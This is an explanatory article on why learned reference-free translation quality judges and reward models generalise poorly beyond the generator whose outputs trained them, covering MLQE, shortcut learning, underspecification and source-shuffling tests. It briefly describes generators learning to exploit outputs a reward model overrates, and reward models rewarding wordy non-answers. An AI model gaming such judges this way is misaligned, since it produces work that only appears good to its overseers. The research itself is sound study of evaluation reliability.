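# Why learned quality judges fail outside the system they were trained to grade

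## What a reference-free quality judge is and how it is trained

A reference-free quality judge is a trained model that takes a source and an output and returns a score or a verdict on the output, without a known correct answer to compare it with. The source and output may be a sentence and its translation, or a question and a language model's reply. Most of the research comes from machine translation, where the task is called quality estimation (QE). The system that produces the outputs, such as a translation engine or a chatbot, is called the generator. Developers usually train a judge on scored outputs from one generator or a few. The judge can then learn which mistakes those generators tend to make, which is different from learning to check whether an output fits its source. This difference doesn't show as long as the judge grades the same generators.

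A reference-free judge is a function f(x, y) that scores an output y given its source x. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for translation, with a higher score for a better translation. The function does not take a reference (a trusted translation of the same source) as input. Older automatic measures such as BLEU need one because they count the words and phrases that the output shares with it.

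### Why people want scores without references

Reference translations cost money, and many languages have hardly any. Kocyigit, Lee and Wijaya (2022), in *Better Quality Estimation for Low Resource Corpus Mining*, add that a reference often treats one wording as the only right answer, which biases the evaluation. There is also no reference when someone uses a translation engine, because a user who already had a translation would not need the engine.

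People do without references more out of necessity than preference. In the 2025 evaluation contest at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, baseline measures with access to a reference still beat large language models at scoring single segments (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

The most common use is filtering. *Embedding Similarity Is Not Quality Estimation* (Zaikis, Biondo and colleagues, 2026) describes a production pipeline at the translation company Welocalize in which a segment that scores above a threshold can go out without human review. Human annotators had passed only 41.1% of the 10,000 segments in the paper's sample, so a judge that scores too high would send a lot of bad text to customers. Judges also filter training data, because sentence pairs collected from the web run into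 the millions, too many for people to read.

People also use judges to choose among candidate translations. Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2020), in *TransQuest*, mention picking the best translation when several engines are available. Some engines now produce several candidates themselves and keep the one a judge scores highest. This practice is common enough that *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour engines built this way.

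The third use is to train a generator. A judge used this way is called a reward model, and its scores gradually shift the generator towards outputs that score well. If the judge overrates some kind of output, the generator can learn to produce it.

### Adequacy and fluency

A translation is fluent if it reads well by itself, whatever it means, and adequate if it conveys the meaning of its source, even clumsily.

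Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example from Estonian. The source sentence says that people fish Nile perch and kapenta (a small freshwater fish) from Lake Tanganyika. The engine translated this as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." The translation is grammatical and only a little odd, so a reader who knows no Estonian could not tell that the fish and the lake are missing. Fluency depends only on the translation y, but adequacy also depends on the source x, so a judge has to compare the two to catch errors like this one.

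### The human labels

A judge learns from scores that people have given, and translation researchers collect these in three main forms.

In direct assessment (DA), an annotator reads the source and the translation and gives a number from 0 to 100. The guidelines that Fomicheva's group used tie the numbers to descriptions:

| Score | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Incorrect translation |
| 11–29 | A few correct keywords, but a different overall meaning |
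| 30–50 | Major mistakes |
| 51–69 | Understandable, with the overall meaning intact, but with typos or grammatical errors |
| 70–90 | Meaning closely preserved |
| 91–100 | Perfect translation |

The second form, the human-mediated translation edit rate (HTER), measures how much correction the output needs. A translator corrects the output with as few changes as possible, and the score is the number of edits divided by the number of words in the corrected version. Unlike in direct assessment, lower scores are better, and 0 means that the translator changed nothing.

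Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the third. Annotators mark each error and give it a type and a severity, and each error then costs points. With the weights in the survey by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2024), *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*, a minor error costs 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 10, and the score is

MQM = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) ÷ number of words.

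A twenty-word translation with one minor and one major error therefore scores 1 − 6/20, or 0.7. Users can change the weights to suit the job.

Direct assessment and HTER measure slightly different things, so a judge's standard of quality depends on which label its developers chose. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes an English sentence about a man in a cage who enjoys rubbing the rusted bars. In the Chinese translation, he rubs a rusted pub. Annotators gave the translation a direct assessment of 33 because the meaning is badly wrong, but its HTER was 0.33, a fairly light repair, because only one word is at fault. Another translation in the same data scored 73 on direct assessment because it was faithful, but its HTER was 1.00 because it was literal and the translator rewrote it for style.

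### Building one dataset: MLQE

Much of the work on translation judges uses MLQE (Multilingual Quality Estimation), a dataset whose construction explains a good deal about how those judges behave. The first version, from Fomicheva and colleagues, covers six language pairs: English into German and Chinese, and Romanian, Estonian, Sinhala and Nepali into English.

For each source language, the team took the 100 Wikipedia documents with the most sentences that were in the right language and between 50 and 150 characters long. They removed sentences that appeared in a recently released collection of translated Wikipedia sentences, so that the engines would be less likely to have trained on them. They then drew about 10,000 of the remaining sentences per language pair.

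Next they translated the sentences with one neural engine for each language pair, and the engines varied widely in quality. The English–German engine was trained on 23.7 million sentence pairs and its translations averaged 84.8 out of 100, while the Nepali–English engine was trained on 564,000 and averaged 37.7. For German and Chinese, the team picked sentences whose vocabulary overlapped little with the engine's training data, to get enough poor translations as well as good ones, but the German scores still clustered near the top of the scale.

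Three professional translators then scored each output independently. If their scores spanned more than 30 points, another translator replaced the most divergent rating, and this continued until the scores were closer together. The development and test portions got three more ratings from a second company. Because some annotators score more harshly than others, the team converted each raw score to a z-score by subtracting that annotator's mean and dividing by that annotator's standard deviation. The mean of an output's z-scores is the label that a judge has to predict.

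The final split has 7,000 pairs for training, 1,000 for development and two test sets of 1,000 each. Fomicheva and colleagues later extended the collection to eleven language pairs under the name MLQE-PE, adding corrected translations and, for Russian, sentences from Reddit and a set of proverbs. *IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, reuses the collection's Nepali and Sinhala data and keeps the Estonian data as a control.

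Every output in MLQE is an attempt to translate its own source. The engine was translating the Estonian sentence even when it produced the silver thread and candle, which is a terrible translation. Kocyigit and colleagues point out that the dataset therefore has no unrelated pairs, in which a source is matched with a well-formed sentence that translates something else. It also has no other engine's translations of the same sentences. Ibrahim's group separate the question of whether y is a translation of x at all from the question of how good a translation it is, and they use a different kind of model for the first. In MLQE, the answer to the first question is always yes, at least in intention.

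### The usual model and the usual test

Early judges relied on features that researchers designed by hand. Since about 2020, the standard starting point has been a pretrained multilingual encoder, a neural network that has already learned from large amounts of text in many languages and turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). TransQuest uses the encoder XLM-R, which learned by filling in masked words in 2.5 terabytes of web text from 104 languages.

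The judge itself needs little more. In the main version of TransQuest, the source and the translation go into the encoder as one sequence with a separator between them. The encoder produces a vector for the whole sequence, and a small output layer turns that vector into a single number. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, use much the same arrangement with a two-layer scoring network. Writing s for the human score, their loss for one sentence pair is

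½ (s − f(x, y))².

Training adjusts the weights of the encoder and the scoring layer to minimize this squared error, averaged over the training pairs. The loss depends only on how close the predicted score is to the human score, so using any feature of the pair that helps predict the human score will lower the loss.

Judges vary in architecture and training data. The judge that Welocalize used encodes the source and translation separately, then passes both vectors, their differences and their products to the scoring layer. CometKiwi's developers first trained it on 657,000 human-scored translations from WMT's yearly contests, where many engines compete, and then on MLQE-PE. The contest data adds translations from more engines, but each one is still an engine's attempt to translate the source it is paired with. Newer judges replace the encoder with a larger language model. *MetricX-25 and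 GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a Google judge built on the open-weight model Gemma 3, which still uses a scoring layer trained on human labels.

To test a judge, researchers run it on the held-out pairs and compute the Pearson correlation between its scores and the human ones. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relation. A value of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. Kocyigit's group reran TransQuest on MLQE and got correlations of 0.881 for Romanian–English and 0.408 for English–German.

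A high correlation is good evidence of how a judge performs on the test set, but weak evidence of how it performs on other data. The held-out MLQE sentences come from the same Wikipedia sampling as the training sentences, and the same engine translated them. Correlation is also unaffected by a constant offset, so a judge that scored every translation 20 points too high could still have a perfect correlation of 1. This matters to anyone who filters translations by a fixed score threshold. Zaikis and colleagues found that, on Welocalize's production data, the company's earlier judge ranked a randomly chosen acceptable segment above a randomly chosen unacceptable one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

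WMT has since made Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of the scores themselves, its main measure for sentence scores. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) asked annotators to mark the errors in a translation before scoring it from 0 to 100, and the test covers many competing engines. The organisers also send out "challenge sets", collections of test cases that participants build around particular difficulties. Results on these sets go back to their creators and do not count in the official ranking, which is still based on correlation with human scores.

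### Reward models and language-model judges

Quality judges outside translation are built in much the same way. A language-model judge takes a question and a response, or more often two responses to compare, and outputs a judgment, sometimes with an explanation. Developers can prompt a strong model to do this, but many prefer to fine-tune a smaller one on labelled examples.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges using questions with known answers, including olympiad-style mathematics problems. They sampled 20 responses to each question from each of several language models and used the known answer to determine which were correct. They then paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model and had a teacher model write judgements of the pair. They trained the judge to imitate judgements that reached the right verdict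 and, in some versions, to avoid those that reached the wrong one. The finished judge is reference-free because it sees the question and the two responses but not the known answer. It is tested on how often it picks the correct response.

The labels are verdicts rather than scores as in MLQE, and accuracy replaces correlation as the measure of performance. The labeled outputs are still a sample of what particular generators wrote for particular inputs, so they include many of those generators' typical errors and none of the errors they never make. Kocyigit's group found a symptom of this in translation judges, which sometimes gave a bare date a score close to 1 when it was paired with unrelated source sentences. A correlation of 0.88 on held-out translations from the training engine does not reveal this problem.

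## What one generator's outputs teach a judge and what they leave open

A judge that gives a date a near-perfect score for any source may still have learned everything it could from its training data. Each training pair consists of a source and something the same generator wrote for it. These pairs determine the right score only when one of the generator's usual outputs is paired with the source it was written for.

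### Where the data determine the score

Let p(x) be the probability of drawing source x, and G(y | x) the probability that generator G turns x into output y. The pair (x, y) then enters the training data with probability p(x)G(y | x). Singh and colleagues set up their experiments on language-model judges in much the same way, with separate distributions for questions and responses so that they could change either one independently.

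Annotators don't all give a pair the same score s. Write m(x, y) for the average score that people would give it. The expected squared error for that pair then splits into two parts:

E[(s − f(x, y))²] = Var(s | x, y) + (m(x, y) − f(x, y))².

The first part comes from disagreement among annotators, which no judge can reduce. The second part is zero when the judge's score f(x, y) equals the average human score m(x, y), so that average is the best score a judge can give a pair.

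Training minimises the average squared error over all pairs, and each pair counts in proportion to its probability:

expected squared error = constant + Σ p(x)G(y | x)(m(x, y) − f(x, y))².

If the generator never produces y for x, that pair has zero weight in the loss, so f(x, y) can take any value without changing it. A judge with the lowest possible loss could therefore score an unrelated pair 0, 0.5 or 1.

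A neural translation engine gives almost every string some tiny probability, but a finite sample will not include the very unlikely ones. In MLQE, the 7,000 training sources and 7,000 translations for one language pair could form 49 million pairs, so the annotators scored one in every 7,000. The judge still returns a number for the unscored pairs, and that number depends on the model's architecture, its pretraining and how it was trained. Researchers call the resulting preference for some solutions over others the model's inductive bias.

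### Two judges with the same training loss

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose a fifth of a generator's outputs are dates, which it always translates correctly, so annotators score them 1. The rest are clauses. The generator translates 60% of them correctly, which also score 1, and 40% incorrectly, which score 0.3. Disfluencies, such as repeated words, appear in every wrong clause and in no correct one.

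Judge A compares the output with the source and gives 1 to a correct translation, 0.3 to a botched one and 0 to a translation of some other text. Judge B ignores the source and gives 0.3 to any output with the disfluency and 1 to any other.

| Output | Share of outputs | Human score with its own source | A and B with its own source | A with a random source | B with a random source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
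| Date | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct clause | 48% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong clause | 32% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Average | | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0 | 0.776 |

Both judges reproduce the human score of every training pair. On randomly mismatched pairs, the true score is 0 (leaving aside the rare random match). Judge A gives 0, while Judge B averages

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.12) = 0.776,

exactly as it did in training, because changing the source has no effect on it. Every date gets 1.0, as does every fluent clause. A filter that accepted any pair scoring above 0.9 would let through 68% of the mismatched pairs.

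Many other judges fit the training data equally well, including any weighted average of A and B. Another is judge C, which compares clauses with their sources but gives every date a score of 1. C would average only 0.2 on mismatched pairs and would seem much better than B, yet it would make the same mistake on dates. No date in training ever had a low score, so learning to compare clauses with their sources in general is not enough to correct the scores for dates.

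According to Kocyigit and colleagues, the judge gave dates high scores because it had adapted to the translation engine's errors and because its training data contained no low scores for the basic sentences the engine always got right.

### Why a test from the same generator cannot separate them

Held-out pairs from the same generator also follow p(x)G(y | x). A and B give identical scores to all of them, so both have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, however large the test set is.

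Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a rule like B's a shortcut. A shortcut works on test data that resemble the training data and fails on data that differ from them systematically. Their toy example is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: using shape, using position, or counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance accuracy when the researchers moved the objects. They add that a convolutional network, whose design makes position hard to use, would not have taken this shortcut. Since the training data were the same in both cases,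 the difference in which rule was learned came from the architecture.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure "underspecified" if it could return many models with about equally good held-out performance. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a shortcut predicts the training labels better than the intended rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may reflect information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the most accurate model on that data has to use it.

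The two-judge example is a case of underspecification, because Judge A is also optimal on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of positivity, meaning that some relevant combinations cannot appear in the data. Here, these are the pairs (x, y) for which G(y | x) is zero.

One of their experiments used models much like a translation judge. They pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two English sentences are, changing only the random seed. The models' scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The team then tested the models on pairs such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and measured how closely each model's similarity scores followed the share of women in each profession. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. It was only weakly related to accuracy on the ordinary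 test, so choosing the model with the best test score would have done little to avoid the stereotype.

Reward models vary in the same way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 of them for each task and model size, again changing only the seeds. On a dialogue task, the largest models agreed with human preferences about 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. But when a single reward model was used to pick the best of several new replies, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the chosen replies much lower than it did.

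This variation can also arise after pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on the same preferences, on top of the same frozen language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. They still gave different rewards to identical replies, and the differences were more than a constant offset.

Retraining a judge several times and looking for disagreement is therefore a useful check, but it can miss Judge B. If a model's inductive bias leads to B almost every time, the retrained judges will agree and all be wrong. In one example reported by Eisenstein and colleagues, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and combining it with others reduced the error. In another, every model in the group gave a positive score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user.

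### Why more data may not help

A and B would both still have zero error on a million more pairs from the same generator, so the extra data would give no reason to prefer A over B. In real data the two rules rarely fit equally well, so the amount of data can matter.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when it does. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Apart from a constant, a rule's total cost after N examples is

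L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the number of extra bits that its imperfect predictions cost per example. A and B both have a D of zero. Their costs therefore stay at L for any N, and the rule with the shorter description always wins.

Real generators also make fluent mistakes, such as the translation that turned Nile perch and kapenta into a silver thread and candle. Judge B would overrate these, so its D is above zero, and A becomes the cheaper rule once

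N > (L for A − L for B) ÷ (D for B).

If A took 5,000 more bits to describe than B, for instance, and B wasted a tenth of a bit per pair, the change would come at 50,000 pairs, about seven times the size of an MLQE training set. So more data from the same generator can help as long as the generator makes errors that expose the shortcut. It doesn't help with dates, because the generator makes no errors on them, so Judge C's D stays at zero even when fluent mistakes have ruled out B.

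Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to tell whether a digit was below or above 5, and colour was an easy but unreliable cue. In a second version, small watermarks gave a more accurate cue that was harder to learn. Across the experiments, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a change of cue correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks changed. But the networks moved gradually from one cue to the other, while the theory predicts a sharp switch because it assumes that each rule uses separate features.

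The watermark version also shows how more data can do harm. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on the shape of the digit, but with more they switched to the watermarks, which would not carry over to images from elsewhere. By analogy, a judge trained on several translation engines might, with enough data, learn to recognise each engine's style and score an output partly by that engine's average quality. The experiment included no judges, so it did not test this.

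### Is ignoring the source easier to learn?

Judge B is simpler than Judge A in the everyday sense, because spotting a repeated word is much easier than knowing two languages and checking that each part of the source appears in the translation. It is plausible that training produces B more easily, but most of the evidence comes from images and artificial data.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) matches the example most closely. Its experiments trained networks on data with several features, each enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, and changing the others had no effect on their answers. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) proved that if a single direction in the input is enough to separate the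 classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on that direction, no matter how many more complex features are available.

Most translation judges are built on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared Transformers with plain multi-layer networks on parity problems. The input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity resembles checking a translation in that no single bit reveals anything about the label, just as neither the source nor the output alone reveals whether they match.

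Transformers handled noisy labels better in these tests, but even with a lot of data, they had trouble learning complex features that predicted the label very well. When Paren kept the number of training steps fixed, adding distinct examples sometimes lowered the Transformers' accuracy because they learned more slowly. The comparison is limited because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain networks at the same width setting and used a different learning rate. They also learned from bit strings, with no prior knowledge of language.

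Researchers also disagree about what "simple" means. Paren lists several definitions, including a decision boundary with few straight pieces, a function that a small model can learn, and a function that a short program can compute. Without a fixed definition, researchers can call a feature simple just because a network learned it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a numerical measure of how available a labelling is to a network. In a pretrained image network, shortcut labels scored higher on this measure than the true labels. However, the researchers had found those shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result is more a check on the measure than a prediction of what a new network will learn.

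Experiments with language show that models don't always learn the simpler rule. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary development data. The researchers then tested whether the models could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this test ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

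According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better models in that group used syntax, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. All started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples, but differences in the final layer's random starting values and the order of the examples were enough to lead them to different rules.

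A network can also combine a simple rule with a complex one. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studied data in which a simple feature worked only for certain subgroups. The networks still used complex features, and the paper compares their behaviour to a decision tree with several levels. A judge that learned this way could become Judge C, which uses a shortcut for dates and a real comparison for clauses.

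Small design choices can also affect which kinds of change a judge handles well. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two reward models that share the same language model, training data and loss. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer on top of the language model's internal vector for the prompt and response. An implicit one scores a response by how much more probable it is under the trained model than under the original. The implicit model relied more on the particular words in a response and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but it did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

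### What a pretrained encoder changes

The argument so far shows that the training data permit Judge B, but not that any real judge is a Judge B. How hard a rule is to learn depends on what the model has already learned. TransQuest's encoder learned from text in many languages before training on human scores. If it already represents a sentence and its translation similarly, comparing them may take little extra learning. Marty and colleagues likewise point out that pretraining can lower the cost L of a more reliable rule. But Kocyigit and colleagues cite earlier work finding that multilingual encoders often place the same sentence in different languages far apart.

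Two judges can match human scores about equally well and still perform very differently on another task. One study compared TransQuest with a second judge that used the same encoder and the same MLQE data but was also trained on two English-only tasks: rating how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one follows from the other. On Nepali–English, their correlations with human scores were almost the same, 0.769 for TransQuest and 0.777 for the second judge. But when each judge had to find the correct translation of a sentence among many candidates, TransQuest succeeded 12% of the time and the second judge 53%. For English–Chinese, the success rates were 5% and 64%.

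The English tasks contain unrelated sentence pairs, which Kocyigit and colleagues believe contributed to the improvement. That would mean the gain doesn't come only from the encoder's pretraining, although what the judge learned from English pairs still had to transfer to translations. It didn't transfer for English–German, where accuracy was 7% for TransQuest and 3% for the new judge. One possible reason is that the German engine was the best of the six and made few serious mistakes, which would leave little in the judge's translation data to learn from. Testing this would require scored translations from a weaker German engine.

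## Judges that score without comparing source and output

A judge that ignores the source can do exactly as well as one that compares source and output on any test drawn from the training generator, as the two-judge example showed. To tell the two apart, researchers must change what the judge sees. In a partial-input test, they train and test a judge on only the source or only the output and measure how much accuracy it loses. They can also give a trained judge sources paired with the wrong outputs. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) did both in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* and found the first systematic evidence that translation judges may hardly compare the two texts.

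### The WMT experiments

Sun's team used eight datasets from WMT's 2018 and 2019 quality estimation contests. Each contained output from a single translation engine, either neural or an older statistical one, on text from one technical or scientific field. The labels were HTER scores, capped at 1 (the worst score). The judge was a multilingual version of BERT, set up much like TransQuest. The team trained it five times on each dataset and averaged the correlations.

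The labels were heavily skewed towards good translations. On the 2019 English–German test set, 15.8% of the outputs had an HTER above 0.3, but the judge predicted a value that high for only 2.3%. It identified 14.5% of the bad outputs and missed about six in every seven. The bad outputs it identified make up about 2.3% of the test set, which matches the total share it flagged, so nearly everything it flagged was bad.

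That doesn't prove that the judge ignored the source. Any model trained on squared error predicts values near the average when it cannot tell good cases from bad ones. For a well-calibrated judge, the standard deviation of the predictions equals that of the labels multiplied by the correlation between predictions and labels. The correlation here was 0.423, so we would expect the predictions to be less than half as spread out as the labels, whichever text the judge relied on.

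Sun and colleagues also found words and symbols associated with good scores. In the English–German data, 37.1% of the translations contained a double quotation mark, and 73.6% of those had an HTER below 0.1 (almost no editing). The word "klicken" (click) appeared in 13.2%, and 82.8% of those were below 0.1 too. The sentences came from a software manual full of instructions like "Click X to go to Y", so a judge could do well by linking such cues to good scores. But most of the 2019 outputs had an HTER below 0.1, so the cues are weaker than they appear from these percentages.

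This table shows the results of the partial-input tests. The source-only and output-only columns give each judge's correlation as a percentage of the full judge's correlation. The last column gives the correlation after the team shuffled the sources.

| Dataset | Engine | Full judge | Source only | Output only | Sources shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 English–German | statistical | 0.597 | 71.2% | 100.3% | 0.030 |
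| 2018 English–German | neural | 0.456 | 92.5% | 88.4% | −0.017 |
| 2018 English–Czech | statistical | 0.609 | 88.2% | 96.1% | 0.047 |
| 2018 English–Latvian | statistical | 0.509 | 82.5% | 93.9% | 0.012 |
| 2018 English–Latvian | neural | 0.621 | 68.8% | 77.3% | 0.030 |
| 2018 German–English | statistical | 0.697 | 62.0% | 81.2% | 0.014 |
| 2019 English–German | neural | 0.423 | 94.6% | 90.5% | 0.002 |
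| 2019 English–Russian | neural | 0.439 | 75.2% | 95.9% | −0.036 |

On five of the eight datasets, a judge given only the translation reached at least 90% of the full judge's correlation. On 2019 English–German, a judge given only the source reached 94.6% of it. Sun and colleagues report that the winning system in the 2019 contest got its best word-level results without using the source to mark errors in the translation or the translation to mark words in the source.

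The 2019 English–German figures also suggest that the source and the output gave the judge much the same information. The source-only correlation was about 0.400 and the output-only correlation about 0.383. If the two sets of predictions had been uncorrelated, combining them would have given a correlation of √(0.400² + 0.383²), or about 0.55. The full judge reached only 0.423.

### The shuffled-source test

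Sun and colleagues shuffled the source sentences so that they no longer matched the outputs, and changed the HTER labels to 1.0. A judge that compares the two texts should predict close to 1.0 for every pair. The reported correlations fell to between −0.04 and 0.05, which they took as confirmation that the judges "fail to model adequacy".

They cannot have calculated these numbers exactly as they describe. The Pearson correlation between predictions f and labels s is

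r = covariance(f, s) ÷ (standard deviation of f × standard deviation of s).

If every label is 1.0, the labels have a standard deviation of zero and r is undefined. The team must have done something else, and what the result means depends on what they did.

The shuffled test set may have kept each output's original HTER label. A judge that ignores the sources would then have kept its whole correlation, so a fall to zero would be evidence that the judge did use the source. Or the test set may have mixed shuffled pairs, labelled 1.0, with intact pairs. A judge that couldn't tell the two groups apart would then have a correlation near zero, which would support the paper's conclusion.

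The numbers are therefore weak evidence. But Sun and colleagues also say that the judges gave good scores to fluent translations and simple sources, whether or not the translation matched the source. That fits the partial-input results, as does TransQuest's later failure to find correct translations among many candidates.

Replacing the source and comparing average scores before and after shows how much a metric depends on the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) reports this test on 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions, with each source replaced by another from the same language pair. The average score from COMET, a widely used trained metric, fell only from 0.88 to 0.84, while the average from XCOMET-XXL, a related metric, fell from 0.85 to 0.44. XCOMET-XXL's drop was about ten times as large, even though both metrics had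 the same inputs. Those inputs included a correct reference translation, so COMET's small drop doesn't show how a reference-free judge would behave.

### Why a source alone predicts quality

A judge can grade a translation it has never seen, mainly because some source sentences are harder to translate than others and an engine does worse on the hard ones.

If all the translations come from one generator, a judge could score them perfectly from the source alone. When the generator always translates x as G(x), the average human score for that translation is m(x, G(x)), which depends only on x. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022) make this argument in *PreQuEL* against Sun and colleagues, who had called the WMT datasets "cheatable". An ideal source-only model could simulate the translation engine, so its success would not by itself reveal a flaw in the data.

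Real source-only models fall well short of that ideal. Don-Yehiya's team trained theirs on the MLQE data, which Sun and colleagues had helped to build as a remedy for the faults they had found. It has more varied vocabulary, a wider range of quality for some languages, and direct assessment in place of HTER. The source-only models still did fairly well on it:

| Language pair and training | Source only | Full judge (TransQuest) |
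|---|---|---|
| English–German, human scores | 0.196 | 0.381 |
| English–German, with extra training on COMET scores | 0.315 | 0.429 |
| Estonian–English, human scores | 0.602 | 0.767 |

These source-only correlations are between 51% and 78% of the full judge's, compared with 94.6% on WMT's 2019 English–German data, so the new dataset seems to have reduced the problem without removing it. The type of label explains some of the difference. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained the same source-only model on English–German HTER scores, its correlation was 0.322 instead of 0.196.

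One learned judge of translation quality tended to predict worse translations for longer sentences, sentences with more verbs, and sentences with unusual word sequences. It relied too much on these features. Sentence length, for instance, correlated at −0.29 with the model's predictions but only −0.13 with the human scores.

Much of what makes a source sentence hard to translate is common to different engines. One source-only model was trained to predict COMET scores for a single engine's translations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.652 with that engine's scores on new sentences and 0.610 with a second engine's. Difficulty carries over less well to other target languages. The predictions of a model trained on English–German had a correlation of 0.377 with human scores for German translations and 0.260 with human scores for Chinese ones.

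Automatic scores are also predictable from the source. In *Return to the Source*, Fernicola, Bernardini and colleagues (2023) translated about 14,000 English segments into German with a commercial engine and scored the results with four metrics. They trained models to predict those scores from the English alone. The best correlations were 0.420 for BERTScore, 0.477 for a reference-free version of COMET, 0.589 for a metric based on word overlap, and 0.688 for TransQuest, which was trained on a single engine's outputs. Some of this predictability may come from the mix of texts, since segments from Ubuntu software files averaged 33 characters and those from the European Parliament 152. The study also had no human scores to show how much of TransQuest's dependence on the source was justified.

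Whether a judge benefits from predicting difficulty depends on how researchers group translations when they test it. They can compare the same engine's translations of different sources, or different engines' translations of the same source. Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* that the first method favours metrics that predict how hard the source is. Under the second method, a source-only judge gives every translation the same score, so it can't rank them. The standard test on MLQE has to use the first method because the dataset has only one engine per language pair.

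Proietti's team measured the size of this effect on the WMT24 data, which has 11 to 19 translations of each segment. They used Kendall correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order, and averaged it across translators. Counting the words and punctuation marks in the source gave 0.121, and their model Sentinel-src-24, which sees only the source, reached 0.182. XCOMET, a strong recent judge that was given the translations but no references, scored only modestly higher, at 0.221.

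WMT used earlier models of this kind, called sentinel metrics, in its 2024 contest to check whether its evaluation methods were fair. A sentinel receives only part of the input, so it should rank low. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares several ways of evaluating metrics. The source-only sentinel ranked 25th under some of them but 13th under another, and a sentinel given only the translation ranked as high as sixth.

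Don-Yehiya and colleagues object to the word "cheatable", but they still think judges should have to use both the source and the output. They recommend training and testing judges on outputs from several translation engines, so that a judge cannot succeed by simulating one of them. They also recommend including source sentences paired with translations of unrelated sentences.

### Small changes to good translations

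Mismatched pairs are an extreme test, because almost nothing in the output fits the source. In *Pushing the Right Buttons*, Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues (2021) tested much smaller changes by automatically editing machine translations into English that annotators had rated at least 0.7 out of 1. Six types of edit kept the meaning, such as removing punctuation or swapping "the" for "such". Eight changed it, such as deleting "not", dropping or replacing a content word, or replacing the translation with a copy of the source.

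One study tested five judges: three versions of TransQuest, an older recurrent network called OpenKiwi, and SentSim, which measures the similarity of source and translation without training on human scores. On Russian–English, the main version of TransQuest gave the original translations an average of 0.81. The average fell to 0.78 after edits that kept the meaning and to 0.66 after edits that changed it. On Sinhala–English, the three averages were 0.71, 0.65 and 0.64, so the judge hardly distinguished the two types of edit. OpenKiwi's average on Russian–English was 0.78 for the original translations and after both types of edit.

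The larger drop on Russian–English may not mean that TransQuest compares the texts, because many of the edits that changed the meaning also damaged the English. One turned "widespread outrage" into "widespread Ferris", which a judge could mark down without comparing it to the Russian.

Deleting a negation is a cleaner test because the sentence usually stays fluent. One source sentence was about a man who had not intended to offend Buddhism. Deleting the negation from its translation lowered TransQuest's score from 0.83 to 0.82. Deleting negations or replacing words with their antonyms generally lowered its scores about as little as the harmless edits did. The exception was Nepali–English, where only four sentences contained a negation. Omitting or inserting words also had relatively little effect.

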